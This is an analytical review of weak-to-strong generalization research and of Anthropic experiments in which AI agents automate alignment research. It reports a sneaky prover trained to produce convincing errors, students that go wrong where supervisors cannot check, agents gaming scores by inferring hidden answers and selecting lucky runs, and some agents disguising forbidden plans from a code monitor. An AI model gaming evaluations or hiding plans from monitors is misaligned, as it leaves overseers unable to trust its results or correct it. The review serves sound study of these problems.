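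In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover got the multiplication wrong, giving 5 times 9 as 36. By the third round, it multiplied correctly but got the relationship between the ages wrong, making Shawna 15 and her father 75, an error that a hurried reader who checks only the arithmetic would miss.

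In theory, the game works if the verifier first commits to a way of judging and the prover then gives its best response. Kirchner and colleagues proved that such a stable outcome exists exactly when two conditions can both hold: the helpful prover is always correct and convincing, and no sneaky prover can get a wrong answer accepted. The proof allows the prover to be any function, so it doesn't guarantee that real neural networks will reach that outcome.

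The helpful prover became more accurate over successive rounds, and by the end people could judge its solutions as well as those of the starting model. Making solutions easier for a small model to check had also made them easier for people to check, even though nobody had trained the prover on human opinions about clarity. The sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch, although that evidence comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

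Training the helpful prover to be legible as well as correct improved its accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone, a loss the researchers called a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60% with legibility training and 80% with training for correctness alone.

Training also depended on the verifier's size, and went well when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When the two were equally large, the prover became accurate but hard to follow, perhaps because it could predict the verifier's mistakes. Burns and his coauthors had worried that a strong student might likewise predict its supervisor's mistakes. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, so a method meant for supervising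 ever more capable models may stop working when the gap between prover and verifier gets too wide. The experiments also relied on a single set of easy problems with known answers.

This project lost its people sooner than the other two. Three of the six authors had left OpenAI by the time the paper appeared, and Kirchner later worked on automated alignment research at Anthropic. The clearest follow-ups come from outside the team, such as *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), which extends the theory to games with several provers and verifiers.

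Kim and Lee, at the South Korean university KAIST, tested a remedy that Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. One model, the solver, focuses on getting the right answer, and a second, the translator, turns its work into a solution that is easy to check. Kirchner and colleagues also suggested this separation for safety, because a model trained to make its reasoning look good might learn to hide its intentions there.

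The trained solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translator got 56.9%. A prover trained by a method similar to the 2024 one got 22.3%. Part of that gap may be because Kim and Lee gave this prover no room to reason before it wrote its solution. They also used small models from 2023 and 2024, and counted a translation as faithful if it reached the same answer as the solver, even if the reasoning was different. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

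## Weak-to-strong research outside OpenAI, 2024–2026

Researchers outside OpenAI took up the weak-to-strong problem within months of OpenAI's paper. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) cites about 30 papers that followed it. That is a minimum, because authors cite only work they consider relevant. Much of the literature is theory. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) lists 14 theoretical papers that explain the effect in nine ways.

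Researchers could do this work with little computing power, as Burns had promised. One of the earliest papers, *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), tested its main theorem on artificial data using a laptop, and every run finished within two hours.

### Why disagreeing with the supervisor can help

Charikar and colleagues wanted to prove that a student can beat its supervisor, and to calculate by how much. For tasks in which a model predicts a number and mistakes are measured by squared error, they found that the student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree after training, a quantity they called the misfit.

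Suppose a small model scores essays out of ten, but the font strongly affects its scores. It gives one copy of an essay that deserves a 5 a score of 9, and another copy in a different font a 3. A larger model learned in pretraining to ignore fonts, so it has to give both copies the same score. When it trains on the small model's scores, the score with the lowest squared error is their average, 6.

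| Comparison | Calculation | Average squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor and truth | (4² + 2²) / 2 | 10 |
| Student and supervisor (misfit) | (3² + 3²) / 2 | 9 |
| Student and truth | (1² + 1²) / 2 | 1 |

The student's error equals the supervisor's error minus the misfit, or 10 − 9 = 1. The student had no access to the correct score, but it did better than the supervisor because it could not reproduce the part of the labels that depended on the font.

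For the general theorem, let *w* be the supervisor's predictions, *s* the student's and *t* the truth, and let d(a, b) be the average squared difference between two sets of predictions. Then

d(s, t) ≤ d(w, t) − d(s, w)

This holds under three conditions. The functions the student can learn must form a convex set, meaning that if it can learn two functions, it can also learn any weighted average of them. The set must contain the true function. Training must find the function in the set closest to the supervisor's labels.

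The proof treats each function as a point in space, with d as the squared distance. Training moves the student to the point in its set nearest to *w*, which mathematicians call the projection of *w* onto the set. Expanding the square gives

d(w, t) = d(s, t) + d(s, w) + 2E[(t − s)(s − w)]

where E is the average over all inputs. The theorem follows if the last term is never negative. To check this, move the student a small fraction ε of the way from *s* towards *t*. Convexity keeps the new point inside the set, so it can't be closer to *w* than *s* already is. The move changes the squared distance to *w* by

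2εE[(t − s)(s − w)] + ε²d(s, t)

so this quantity can't be negative. When ε is tiny, the second part is negligible next to the first, so the first can't be negative either. In geometric terms, the lines from *s* to *w* and from *s* to *t* meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, and the theorem is a version of Pythagoras's. In the essay example the angle is exactly 90 degrees, which is why the numbers match exactly.

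### Where the assumptions fail

If the two copies in the essay example really did deserve a 9 and a 3, perhaps because the task is to judge presentation, the supervisor would be perfect and the student would still answer 6. The misfit would still be 9, but all of it would be error introduced by the student, because the correct scoring function would no longer be one the student can learn. Charikar and colleagues produced the same reversal by swapping the roles of their large and small models, and again by giving the large model too little pretraining data to learn a good representation.

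This limits the theorem's use for alignment. Researchers can measure the misfit without correct labels, but it shows only how far the student departed from its supervisor. To treat that departure as an improvement, they must be confident that the student represents the task better, which is in doubt when nobody can check the answers.

The guarantee is also useless if the student can copy its supervisor exactly. A large model that noticed fonts could reproduce the 9 and the 3, and both the misfit and the improvement would be zero. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) similarly found, using a different argument, that students improve when the supervisor's mistakes are hard for them to fit without making additional errors. Both results support the worry of Burns and his coauthors that a language model may easily learn human supervisors'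 mistakes.

Convexity holds when researchers train only a model's last layer. It generally fails when they finetune the whole model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Charikar and colleagues tested three non-convex cases on artificial data and found that the gain still tracked the misfit, so the pattern may hold more generally than the proof shows.

They also proved a looser version for cases where the truth lies slightly outside the student's set and the training data is limited. This version adds an error term that shrinks with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving it takes 16 times as many examples. On real data the extra error can be large. In one test, a model trained to predict how well molecules dissolve learned from eight weaker models in turn. For the best of the eight resulting students, the supervisor's error minus the misfit was −0.89, although a squared error can't be negative,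 and the student's actual error was 1.39.

Even so, the calculation was useful for ranking the students. On two of three molecule datasets, the student with the lowest predicted error also performed best of the eight. But the prediction uses the supervisor's true error, which researchers can measure only where they have correct labels.

### From scores to yes-or-no answers

OpenAI's language tasks asked for yes-or-no answers, which the theorem did not cover. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended it to a wide family of error measures called Bregman divergences. Each one comes from a convex (bowl-shaped) function ψ:

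D(a, b) = ψ(a) − ψ(b) − ψ′(b)(a − b)

This is the gap at *a* between the curve and the straight line that touches it at *b*. If ψ(a) is a², the formula reduces to (a − b)², the squared error. Another choice of ψ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are, which differs from the cross-entropy used to train classifiers only by an amount the student can't affect. A form of Pythagoras's inequality holds for the whole family, so the same proof works. For yes-or-no questions it gives

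student's loss ≤ supervisor's loss − KL(s, w)

where both losses are cross-entropy measured against the truth.

Unlike squared distance, KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. If the student (s) assigns a probability of 50% and the supervisor (w) assigns 90%, KL(s, w) is about 0.51 and KL(w, s) is about 0.37. Ordinary finetuning minimizes the second, but the theorem requires the student to minimize the first. The theorem therefore supports a new training method and doesn't explain why OpenAI's worked. Standard classifiers also don't form a convex set, so Mulgund and Pabbaraju trained a weighted average of 100 of them on top of the student. The remaining error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of classifiers.

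Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested the method with the smallest GPT-2 supervising three larger versions on four of the language datasets in OpenAI's public code. Every student had a lower loss than its supervisor, though a lower loss doesn't guarantee more correct answers. Larger students disagreed more with the supervisor and did better. But the students improved by less than the misfit, which under the theorem should have been the minimum improvement. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attributed much of the shortfall to the failure of the theorem's assumption that the student can represent the truth, since their large models made errors even after training on correct labels.

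They left out the fifth dataset, which records human preferences between chatbot answers, because OpenAI's results on it were extremely noisy. The cleanest evidence comes from the tasks least like alignment, as it did in the original paper.

### How much depends on pretraining

Medvedev and colleagues proved that, in random-feature models, a student can outperform its supervisor without pretraining. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (October 2026) refines that result by identifying cases in which the student outperforms the supervisor if and only if one part of the function it is learning is negligible compared with the supervisor's error.

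Yao and colleagues argue that pretraining is decisive for weak-to-strong generalization in language models. In their mathematical model, learning a task means finding one direction in a high-dimensional space. A student that starts at random points almost at a right angle to the correct direction. In 10,000 dimensions, the typical correlation is about 0.01, which is too weak for training to build on when the task is hard. Pretraining finds the strongest pattern in unlabeled data. If that pattern is close enough to the correct direction, training can move the student closer still, despite the errors of its weaker supervisor. The student improves quickly, then stalls at a level determined by those errors.

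They then tested 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different points during pretraining. Models from the same families with about a billion parameters supervised them on judging which of two answers was more helpful or more harmless. The earliest versions, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia, failed to beat their supervisors. Later versions did beat them, and improved for a while before leveling off.

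This is good evidence that the effect develops during pretraining, but it doesn't fully isolate the reason. A barely trained model is bad at judging answers whoever supervises it. In the theory, too, the randomly started student fails even with correct labels. On one Pythia dataset, a student's success correlated closely with how well a linear probe could read the correct answers from its activations (an R² of about 0.90). But the students were themselves linear classifiers on top of a fixed model, so the two measurements are nearly the same. The safest conclusion is that a weak supervisor can't make up for knowledge the student lacks.

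Yao and colleagues accept that strong regularization or a larger network can produce the effect without pretraining. They limit their claim to language models, so their results are compatible with the random-feature theorem.

### Finding a feature the model half knows

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) studied what happens inside the student as it learns. OpenAI had found that weak training made correct answers easier to read from a model's activations, suggesting that it drew out knowledge the model already had. Awano and Suzuki modeled this idea mathematically. Their student is a two-layer network that can already do several tasks. For each task, pretraining has narrowed the relevant feature to a small region of the input space without identifying it exactly. A weak model that specializes in one task then guides the student to the right feature.

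They proved that the number of examples the student needs grows roughly as s^(3/2), where *s* is the number of dimensions in the small region, and hardly depends on the size of the full space. If the full space has a million dimensions and the region has 100, the student needs about 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A learner without the head start would need on the order of a million.

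The student also keeps its other abilities, whereas ordinary finetuning on correct rewards for the same task makes it forget features that resemble the new one. But the two setups differ in more than the supervisor. The weakly supervised student practices on examples it generates itself, mostly from the relevant region, and learns from a mathematically transformed version of the labels, while the ordinary student gets examples from the whole space and untransformed rewards. The better choice of examples, rather than the weak supervisor, could account for much of the difference.

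The proof also guarantees only that the strong model's error will be roughly as low as its supervisor's. It explains how a weak model can efficiently direct a strong one to the right feature, but not why GPT-4 ended up more accurate than its supervisor. Awano and Suzuki tested the theory only on artificial data.

### Supervisors that rely on the wrong clue

Most early studies assumed that the supervisor and student learned from similar, clean data. Liu and colleagues examined what happens when the data contains a spurious correlation, a clue that usually accompanies the right answer without causing it. In a standard test called Waterbirds, most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, so a model can score well by using the background instead of the bird. The exceptions, such as a waterbird on land, make up 5% of the original training images.

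Given enough examples, the student always improves on its supervisor if exceptions make up the same share of the supervisor's and the student's training data. Otherwise, the harm grows with the square of the difference between the two shares, so a gap of 30 percentage points does nine times as much harm as a gap of 10. If exceptions make up 40% of the supervisor's data and 10% of the student's, the student can fail to improve even with unlimited examples.

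Experiments on four image datasets followed the theory and showed, surprisingly, that the student did worse with more balanced data when the supervisor had learned from biased data. This is probably because the supervisor labels exceptions to the bias badly, and a balanced dataset contains more of them.

The finding matters for superalignment because, under the plan, the work people can judge differs from the work the model will do. Collecting more human labels wouldn't remove that mismatch.

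Liu and colleagues also offered a remedy. After the usual weak-to-strong training, they select the examples on which the student is most confident and train it again on those alone. The second round uses a gentler loss:

L = (1 − p^q) / q

Here *p* is the probability the student gives to the supervisor's label, and *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. If the student gives that label only a 1% chance, the penalty is 4.6 under ordinary cross-entropy but about 1.4 under the new loss with *q* at 0.7. Training therefore pushes the student less strongly toward labels it rates as very unlikely. The idea is close to OpenAI's confidence loss, which also favored the student's own predictions when they were confident.

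The remedy improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4.3% on a dataset of faces to 11.7% on one of everyday objects. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose by a relative 21%. The remedy needs no record of which images are exceptions. However, when the supervisor is biased, part of the benefit comes from discarding exceptions, because the student tends to be less confident about them. This is a drawback if the goal is a model that is reliable in rare cases. All of these tests used image classifiers with only the last layer trained, so the gains may not carry over to chatbots.

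### Better labels and several supervisors

Another approach, label refinement, improves the labels before training. The student is given a question with the supervisor's answer, writes a better answer, and trains on the rewritten answers. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, analyzed this by assuming that every answer reflects an underlying concept, such as a way of solving a problem, and that the student has to infer the intended concept from the supervisor's flawed answer. They showed that the refined answers are a mixture of concepts, weighted by how often the student infers each one.

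If the student recovers the right concept from 80% of the supervisor's answers, about 20% of the refined answers will follow a wrong concept, and collecting more refined answers won't change that proportion. Although refinement can correct careless errors, it can't recover what the supervisor intended if the supervisor's answers don't convey it.

The method still has supporters. Yao and colleagues list it among the techniques that improve strong students, and one paper they cite, by Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, is titled "Iterative label refinement matters more than preference optimization under weak supervision." This support is compatible with the method having a permanent error, since it could still be better than the alternatives.

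Charikar and colleagues suggested combining several supervisors, in the hope that a student could learn from each without picking up their separate flaws. Yao and colleagues cite five papers that try some version of this. This approach should work best when the supervisors make different mistakes, but human reviewers often share blind spots, and adding more reviewers won't help with those.

### Students that go wrong where nobody can see

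The most worrying criticism is that conflicting goals can make a student get some questions wrong that it would otherwise have got right. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) found this in *Super(ficial)-alignment*. They used a weak model to teach students to prefer harmless answers, while either directly rewarding the students for leaning towards harmful ones or training them on 4,000 examples of helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness.

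The researchers counted a case as known to a model if, after training on correct labels, the model chose the right answer with at least 75% confidence. Their "deception score" is the share of these new errors that occur on cases known to the student but not to the supervisor. If the conflict causes 100 new errors and 30 of them are on such cases, the score is 0.3.

When the models acted as reward models, every score was around 0.2 or higher, and some were above 0.5. Scores rose as the student became more capable relative to its supervisor. The pattern held when students were trained only on which answer the supervisor preferred, without its confidence, and in further tests with models of up to 70 billion parameters.

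Yang and colleagues concluded that stronger models are more prone to deceive weaker ones. They considered whether this was only because stronger models know more, which leaves more room for errors in the area that the stronger model knows and the weaker one doesn't. In the case they examined, the deception score grew faster than that area did.

But the experiments don't show that the students were tracking their supervisors' knowledge. A supervisor's labels are least reliable where its knowledge is weakest, so they do least to counteract a competing goal there. A student with no representation of its supervisor could show the same pattern. This would also explain why the scores didn't improve when the researchers tried keeping only correct, confident labels. That filter removes the supervisor's guidance on cases outside its knowledge, leaving the competing goal unopposed. The researchers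 acknowledged a similar ambiguity in a test without conflicting goals, where they couldn't separate deception from the effect of more wrong labels.

The simpler explanation is not very reassuring. Whatever the cause, a supervisor that checks only the cases it understands would see good behavior and miss many of the failures. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) focuses on this practical problem. Its main measure counts cases where the student is confidently wrong and the supervisor is unsure, regardless of the student's intent. A broader measure adds errors the student may have inherited from a confidently wrong supervisor. Better labels could fix inherited errors, but errors in cases where the supervisor is unsure need some other kind of check.

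Bootstrapping through one intermediate model, much as OpenAI had done in chess, reduced the deception scores somewhat. Yang and colleagues suggested that the intermediate model's knowledge covered some cases the weak model's didn't, so fewer errors could go unnoticed. Leike's proposal to combine weak labels with scalable oversight follows the same reasoning, since AI assistance also widens what the supervisor can judge. The experiments support his proposal, but they also show that much of the deception remains when only one intermediate model is used.

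### Who paid for the research

Four of these papers name their funders, and OpenAI is not among them.

| Paper | Authors' institutions | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Charikar and colleagues, 2024 | Stanford, Microsoft Research | Simons Investigator Awards |
| Yang and colleagues, 2024 | Renmin University of China, Tencent | National Natural Science Foundation of China, Beijing Nova Program |
| Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025 | University of Illinois Chicago, Stanford | Simons Investigator Awards, US National Science Foundation |
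| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | New York University | US National Science Foundation, US Department of Energy, a university instructorship |

Work on the topic clearly didn't depend on OpenAI's grants, although four papers are a small sample and grant holders such as Li and Arora contributed to the same literature. The public paper and free code reached researchers whom the program never paid, including some in China. Public agencies and a private science funder funded their work.

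It is harder to say what these researchers would have done without OpenAI's work, though some of the theorists would probably have worked on related questions anyway. Computer scientists have studied how to turn weak learners into strong ones since the 1990s, and several groups had shown before 2023 that a student model can outperform its teacher. OpenAI gave the theorists a specific experiment to explain and a reason to connect it with alignment. That connection is looser in some papers than in others. Liu and colleagues, for example, mention superalignment in their opening paragraph but motivate their work with medical images, legal records and self-driving cars, where labels are scarce and biased today.

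## AI agents take up the weak-to-strong problem in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents worked on the weak-to-strong problem. Wen and colleagues set up nine copies of the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model as agents that could propose ideas, write code, train models and choose what to try next. They measured results by performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling that a student closes. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days, while two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days on the same task.

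The experiment combined the subject of OpenAI's 2023 paper with the Superalignment team's larger goal of building an automated alignment researcher. Leike and Kirchner were among the five people who ran it.

### How the agents worked

The weak supervisor and the strong student both came from Qwen, a family of open models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters, and the student, a newer model, had 4 billion. With models this small, each training run took less than two hours. The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot answers, as a reward model does.

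Wen and colleagues removed the correct labels from the agents' workspaces. An agent could send its student's predictions to a separate server as often as it liked and get back a PGR. The agents shared findings on a forum and could download one another's code. They worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and use of Claude, or $22 an hour.

The comparison with people is less impressive than it sounds because the two researchers were setting a baseline. They spent their week tuning four existing methods, such as training only on labels the weak supervisor was confident about, and the agents started with their code. Nobody gave a human team 800 hours and the freedom to invent something new. The experiment does show that agents can quickly and cheaply improve on published methods that people have tuned with some care.

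### Why nine copies needed nine starting points

Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, deliberately vague research direction, such as using interpretability tools or thinking about reweighting the training data. They also ran nine agents without directions. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), those agents soon settled on similar ideas and finished at a little under 0.7, almost three times the human baseline.

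To track this, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods, and then calculated the entropy of the mix:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here each *p* is the share of agents working on one family. Nine agents on nine different families give an entropy of 3.2 bits. If six of them try self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions, and the other three combine several models, the entropy is 0.9 bits. If all nine work on the same family, it is zero. Without assigned directions, entropy fell quickly as the agents crowded into a few families. Copies of one model probably favor the same approaches at first, so running nine of them speeds up the work without adding much variety.

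In development runs, the agents did worse with more detailed guidance, such as a fixed workflow or a list of specific ideas that Claude had written beforehand. Agents left to organize their own work tended to test an idea's main assumption with a small experiment before starting a full training run. Wen and colleagues did not test these findings at full scale.

### One of the methods, step by step

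One agent developed a method called "EM posterior", which reached a PGR of 0.78. It corrects the weak labels before the student trains on them:

1. Ask the strong model, before any training, which of two answers is better. Repeat the question in several wordings and with the answers in both orders, to see how strong and how steady its preference is.
2. Estimate how reliable the weak supervisor is on examples like this one, based on its confidence, the strong model's preference and whether the two agree.
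3. Combine the two opinions with Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to get a corrected label.
4. Train the strong model on the corrected labels, use its improved predictions to correct the labels again, and repeat once more.

Suppose the strong model gives answer A an 80% chance of being better, but the weak supervisor picks B, and the supervisor is right 60% of the time on such examples. The corrected probability for A is

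(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73

so the student trains towards A despite the supervisor's vote. If the strong model had no preference, its 80% would be 50%, the result would be 0.40, and the label would simply repeat the supervisor's choice. The method therefore depends on the strong model having useful opinions before training starts.

Another agent's method, in which the weak supervisor played a fairly small part, reached 0.93. It started with Burns's technique from Berkeley, a probe that looks for a direction in the strong model's activations corresponding to truth. The agent used the probe to decide which weak labels to trust, then made small random changes to the student, favoring those that made its answers more confident and less dependent on the order of the options.

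### Where the methods stopped working

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods for chatbot answers to checking mathematics and computer code, changing only the settings. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about double the human baseline for coding. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics, but on coding its student did worse than the supervisor. That method relied on the strong model's untrained judgments, which were much poorer for code.

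The researchers also tried EM posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which is within the noise. Sonnet's initial preferences between answers were too weak to correct many labels, much like the case above where the strong model has no preference. They had asked Sonnet only for a one-word choice between A and B, and suspected that letting it reason first would have worked better.

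The trial tested EM posterior, which had scored 0.78, well below the agents' best result. Anthropic nevertheless described it as a test of their most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method's results had vanished in production. The trial is still a warning about moving from small models to large ones, but it doesn't show how the top method would have done.

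The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In mathematics, one discovered that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, and ignored the supervisor. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some used repeated scoring to select lucky training runs or to infer a few of the hidden answers. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten for the whole project.

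Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but 0.97 is probably still somewhat too high, because the best of hundreds of ideas tried on the same test will owe part of its score to luck. The results on mathematics and coding are better evidence that the agents had found something real.

### Why 0.97 is not an improvement on the 2023 scores

A PGR of 0.97 is not necessarily a tenfold advance on the roughly 10% that plain finetuning typically recovered on reward modeling in 2023, because PGR is a fraction of the gap between two particular models. An improvement of six percentage points is a PGR of 1 when the ceiling is six points above the supervisor, and 0.2 when it is 30 points above. The models and data also differed. OpenAI had used models up to GPT-4 and private ChatGPT data, while Wen and colleagues used two small open models and public data.

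The rules had changed too. OpenAI's researchers had held back GPT-4 and some datasets until the end, while Anthropic's agents could check their score at any time. OpenAI had mainly wanted to know how a strong model generalizes from weak labels, but Wen and colleagues allowed any method of drawing out the strong model's abilities, including ones that barely use those labels.

The fair comparison is with 0.23, the best that the older methods managed on the same models and data.

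### Ten more problems with a score

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 a more practical task. For each of ten common alignment failures, five agents had up to 48 hours to find a way to train it out of a small open model. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents could not copy behavior from Claude or any stronger model, and an automated monitor read their code before it ran.

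Three to five public tests measured each failure. For each test, the score was

(trained model − original model) / (perfect score − original model)

This has the same form as PGR, with a perfect score in place of the strong ceiling. The researchers combined the test scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them instead of adding them, so an agent can't make up for ignoring one test by doing well on the others. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is zero.

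| Failure | Behavior to remove | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating what it privately knows to be false, under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group determine what it writes | 60% |
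| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a further test the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. These results are stronger evidence of generalization than those of the April study, although the larger models were still small.

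Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. Each had worked in the field for at least a year, had written a paper on one of the ten failures, and could spend up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of them, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities.

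The human researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic reported that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%, but those figures compare the average of the agents' final results with the average of six untested proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues did not treat this as a direct contest, and suggested that people choose the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

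Giving the agents a starting direction no longer helped. Thirty runs that began from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own, and agents that explored more widely did no better. One likely reason is that the agents first read the large existing literature on these failures. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published technique. Converging early does little harm when the popular method is good, but the agents also made the least progress on sycophancy.

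A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most involved rerunning an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated a test's format or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, so it could have missed cheating that the model doesn't recognize. Chen and colleagues first titled the paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but later dropped "Reliably" and limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which describes the evidence better.

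In the experiment closest to the Superalignment plan, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best needed only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. A somewhat weaker model had helped align a stronger one at production scale, which the April method had not achieved.

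The two models were close in general ability, though, scoring 156 and 158 on one index. The early Opus had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 also picked its winner using the same audit that produced the final score, an advantage that Anthropic's ordinary training may not have had.

### Judging ideas that nobody can score

Much alignment research can't be scored automatically. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell good safety research proposals from bad ones. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and asked ten safety researchers to rate them. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, with the researchers' preferences as the correct answers.

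Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and every other model that Baig and colleagues tested scored within the range of chance. They estimated that a human researcher would score 77%.

When two proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it, despite being warned not to. This bias caused some of Fable's errors. Fable reached 69% accuracy on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. Removing the question raised accuracy on same-question pairs by 17 points. The overall score may therefore somewhat understate the models' judgment.

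The human score also depended on discussion and on which pairs were counted. Before discussion, researchers agreed 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% when they reported strong confidence, and to 77% once Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that the models had no chance to confer. A co-author accepted that it might be fairer to say models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

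These figures matter for the 2023 plan because Leike had argued that judging research is much easier than producing it. Experienced people disagreed almost half the time, which suggests that judging isn't easy. But they had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and all the proposals came from the same model, so many of the choices may have been close. People did much better when the difference between proposals was large. Still, an automated researcher would produce many proposals of similar quality, and somebody would have to choose among them.

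Models do far better when an experiment's result settles the question. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight fixed AI research problems and measured how well they designed a series of experiments, while a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert with less than half the computing, though with so few problems the advantage could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.4 times. Opus 5.5 is newer than any model in the August test, so part of the contrast may be due to progress in the models. But in *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness when they compared AI proposals with the papers that researchers went on to publish. The models chose broad directions similar to the researchers' but were far behind on concrete approaches.

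### Whether the problem lasted because it is useful or because it is easy to score

The April study can be read as a success for the Superalignment program. Two of the team's researchers took its first problem to another company, kept its metric, and built a narrow version of the automated researcher that OpenAI had promised. This was around the time Leike had expected such a system to be mostly finished. Anthropic chose the problem partly for convenience and partly because, if agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many fields, developers could use it to train later agents on work that is hard to judge, such as planning a research project.

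But Anthropic also called the problem "unusually well-suited to automation", because it has a single objective measure of success. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains why that limits the problem's value. It separates crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Alignment research has many fuzzy tasks because nobody can safely put a dangerous model in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what happens. Researchers have to use stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply about the model they care about.

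They argue that agents could produce a convincing but wrong case for a model's safety even if none of them intended to deceive. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Evidence from many copies of one model may also share a flaw. Suppose five safety tests each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five pass it is one in 100,000. If all five miss the same dangerous models, it is one in ten. A reviewer who wrongly assumed independence would be far too confident, and no single test result would look wrong.

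By this standard, the agents took over the easier part of the work. Bowkis and colleagues list inventing weak-to-strong generalization and PGR among the things AI might do at a later stage of automation. Burns and his coauthors had to decide that a small model could stand in for a person, work out where the analogy might fail, and choose what to measure, while the agents received all of that with their instructions.

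There is still a good case for handing the scored work to agents. On LessWrong, frmsaul (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that automating such tasks would free people to decide which measures matter and to study the threats behind them. AI companies already use scored problems to speed up work on capabilities, so safety research could fall behind if it has none. The argument works only if people spend the time saved on the harder questions and don't start choosing problems because agents can score them.

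The August study suggests that the weak-to-strong problem survived mostly because it is easy to score. Agents also made progress on ten other failures using public tests, most of them unrelated to OpenAI's program. The agents needed a reliable score, and weak-to-strong generalization had one. Its code was also public, and two researchers at Anthropic knew the problem well. Without the 2023 paper, Anthropic could probably have tested automated researchers on something else.

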